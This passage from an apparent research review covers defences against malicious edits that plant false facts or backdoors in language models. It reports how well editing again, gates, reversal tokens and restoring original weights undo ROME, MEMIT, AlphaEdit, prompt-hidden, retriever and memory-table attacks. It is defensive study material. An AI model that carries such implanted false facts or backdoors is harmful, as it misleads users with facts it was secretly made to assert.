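| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% / 74% | 85% / 85% | 97% / 77% | 99% / 47% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 84% / 90% | 81% / 94% | 95% / 93% | 97% / 77% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 62% / 70% | 65% / 84% | 97% / 85% | 98% / 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 87% | 61% / 86% |
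| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 59% / 55% | 59% / 77% | 47% / 49% | 38% / 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 50% / 57% | 51% / 79% | 41% / 49% | 40% / 46% |

Editing again kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, while the gates usually kept more on zsRE, so neither approach is better overall. ROME edits were easier to reverse than those of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which spread each edit over several layers. The scores for reversed facts overstate the effect of reversal, because the test used paraphrases on which some edits had never worked. Before any reversal, the edited models in the table already matched the original model on 21% to 31% of the CounterFact questions.

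Editing again is the better way to undo a single bad fact. It usually kept more than 95% of the other edits and recovered the old answer about as often as the gates did. This is useful because an attacker may well have changed only one fact.

Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on paraphrased prompts because a defender wouldn't know the attacker's exact wording. When they tested the ROME-edited models with the original prompts, recovery on CounterFact fell from 96% to 59% for GPT-2 XL and from 76% to 46% for Llama 3. A defender who checks only a few paraphrases could therefore think an edit is gone when the attacker's own prompt still triggers it.

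Results became less stable with 1,000 edits in the model. For 50 facts that AlphaEdit had changed in GPT-2 XL, the gates recovered 80% of the old answers and kept 76% of the other edits. For MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the gates recovered 30% of the old answers and kept 28% of the other edits, while editing again recovered none of the old answers.

All of this assumes someone has already found the bad edits. A search through a long list of facts could raise thousands of false alarms, far more than the 50 facts that Jiang and colleagues reversed at once. They didn't test the effect of "reversing" a fact that nobody had edited. Checking flagged facts against a reliable source before reversing them would avoid most of this risk.

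### When the false fact is in the prompt

In their earlier work on in-context edits, Youssef and colleagues looked for a way to cancel the effect of a false fact that a service hides in the prompt. They wanted to leave the text in place, although deleting it is the obvious remedy.

A reversal token is an extra embedding that stands for no real word, placed between the hidden text and the user's question. Training rewarded the model for answering as if the hidden text weren't there, and for answering normally when there was none. On 1,000 test edits, one such token restored the original next token 82% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, 79% in GPT-J and 58% in GPT-2 XL, averaged over five training runs. Without the reversal token, the models gave the original next token about 2% of the time or less.

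The tokens also changed roughly 9% to 16% of answers to ordinary questions. Youssef and colleagues suggest using the tokens only after a detector has flagged an edit. Their detector, which needs only the ten highest next-token probabilities, had F1 scores of 80% to 90%.

It isn't clear who would add a new embedding to undo an edit, since this requires control of the model, and a person with that control can often read the prompt and delete the false fact. A developer might build the token into a model that other companies use behind their own interfaces, but the token would presumably make the model ignore those companies' legitimate instructions too. Outsiders could use ordinary tokens more easily. One of these, the marker that opens a text, worked 76% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 61% in GPT-J but didn't help in Llama 3.1.

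### Fine-tuned implants, retrievers and memory tables

The experiments on reversing weight edits covered ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND and close variants. They did not include false facts implanted by fine-tuning, edits to retrievers or changes to memory tables, so it is mostly a guess how well the methods would work in those cases.

If a fine-tuned implant comes as a separate LoRA file, the user can leave that file out. Once someone has merged it into the weights, the change is spread over many matrices and doesn't necessarily lie in their largest terms. The user could also train the model on documents that state the true fact. This would probably take about as much training as the implant did, though Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible claims are easier to implant suggests that the true fact might be easier to implant than the false one. But this training would add a second change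 on top of the first and wouldn't restore the original model.

For a retriever, success means restoring the old ranking. Deleting large terms might work on CareAttack's edits, but the operator would also have to re-encode the collection if the same model encodes the passages. If the attacker had also planted passages, the operator would have to remove them separately, because even the unedited retrievers ranked many of them highly.

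Reversal is most promising for memory tables when the original weights are available. In Fogel and colleagues' small model, restoring the table's rows was enough to disable the backdoor. Their attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed only the fusion weights, so copying those back from the official release would fully undo it. Without the original weights, a defender could try blanking suspicious rows, but this would also remove whatever else those rows contribute. It also wouldn't work against an attack through the fusion weights, which doesn't alter any rows.
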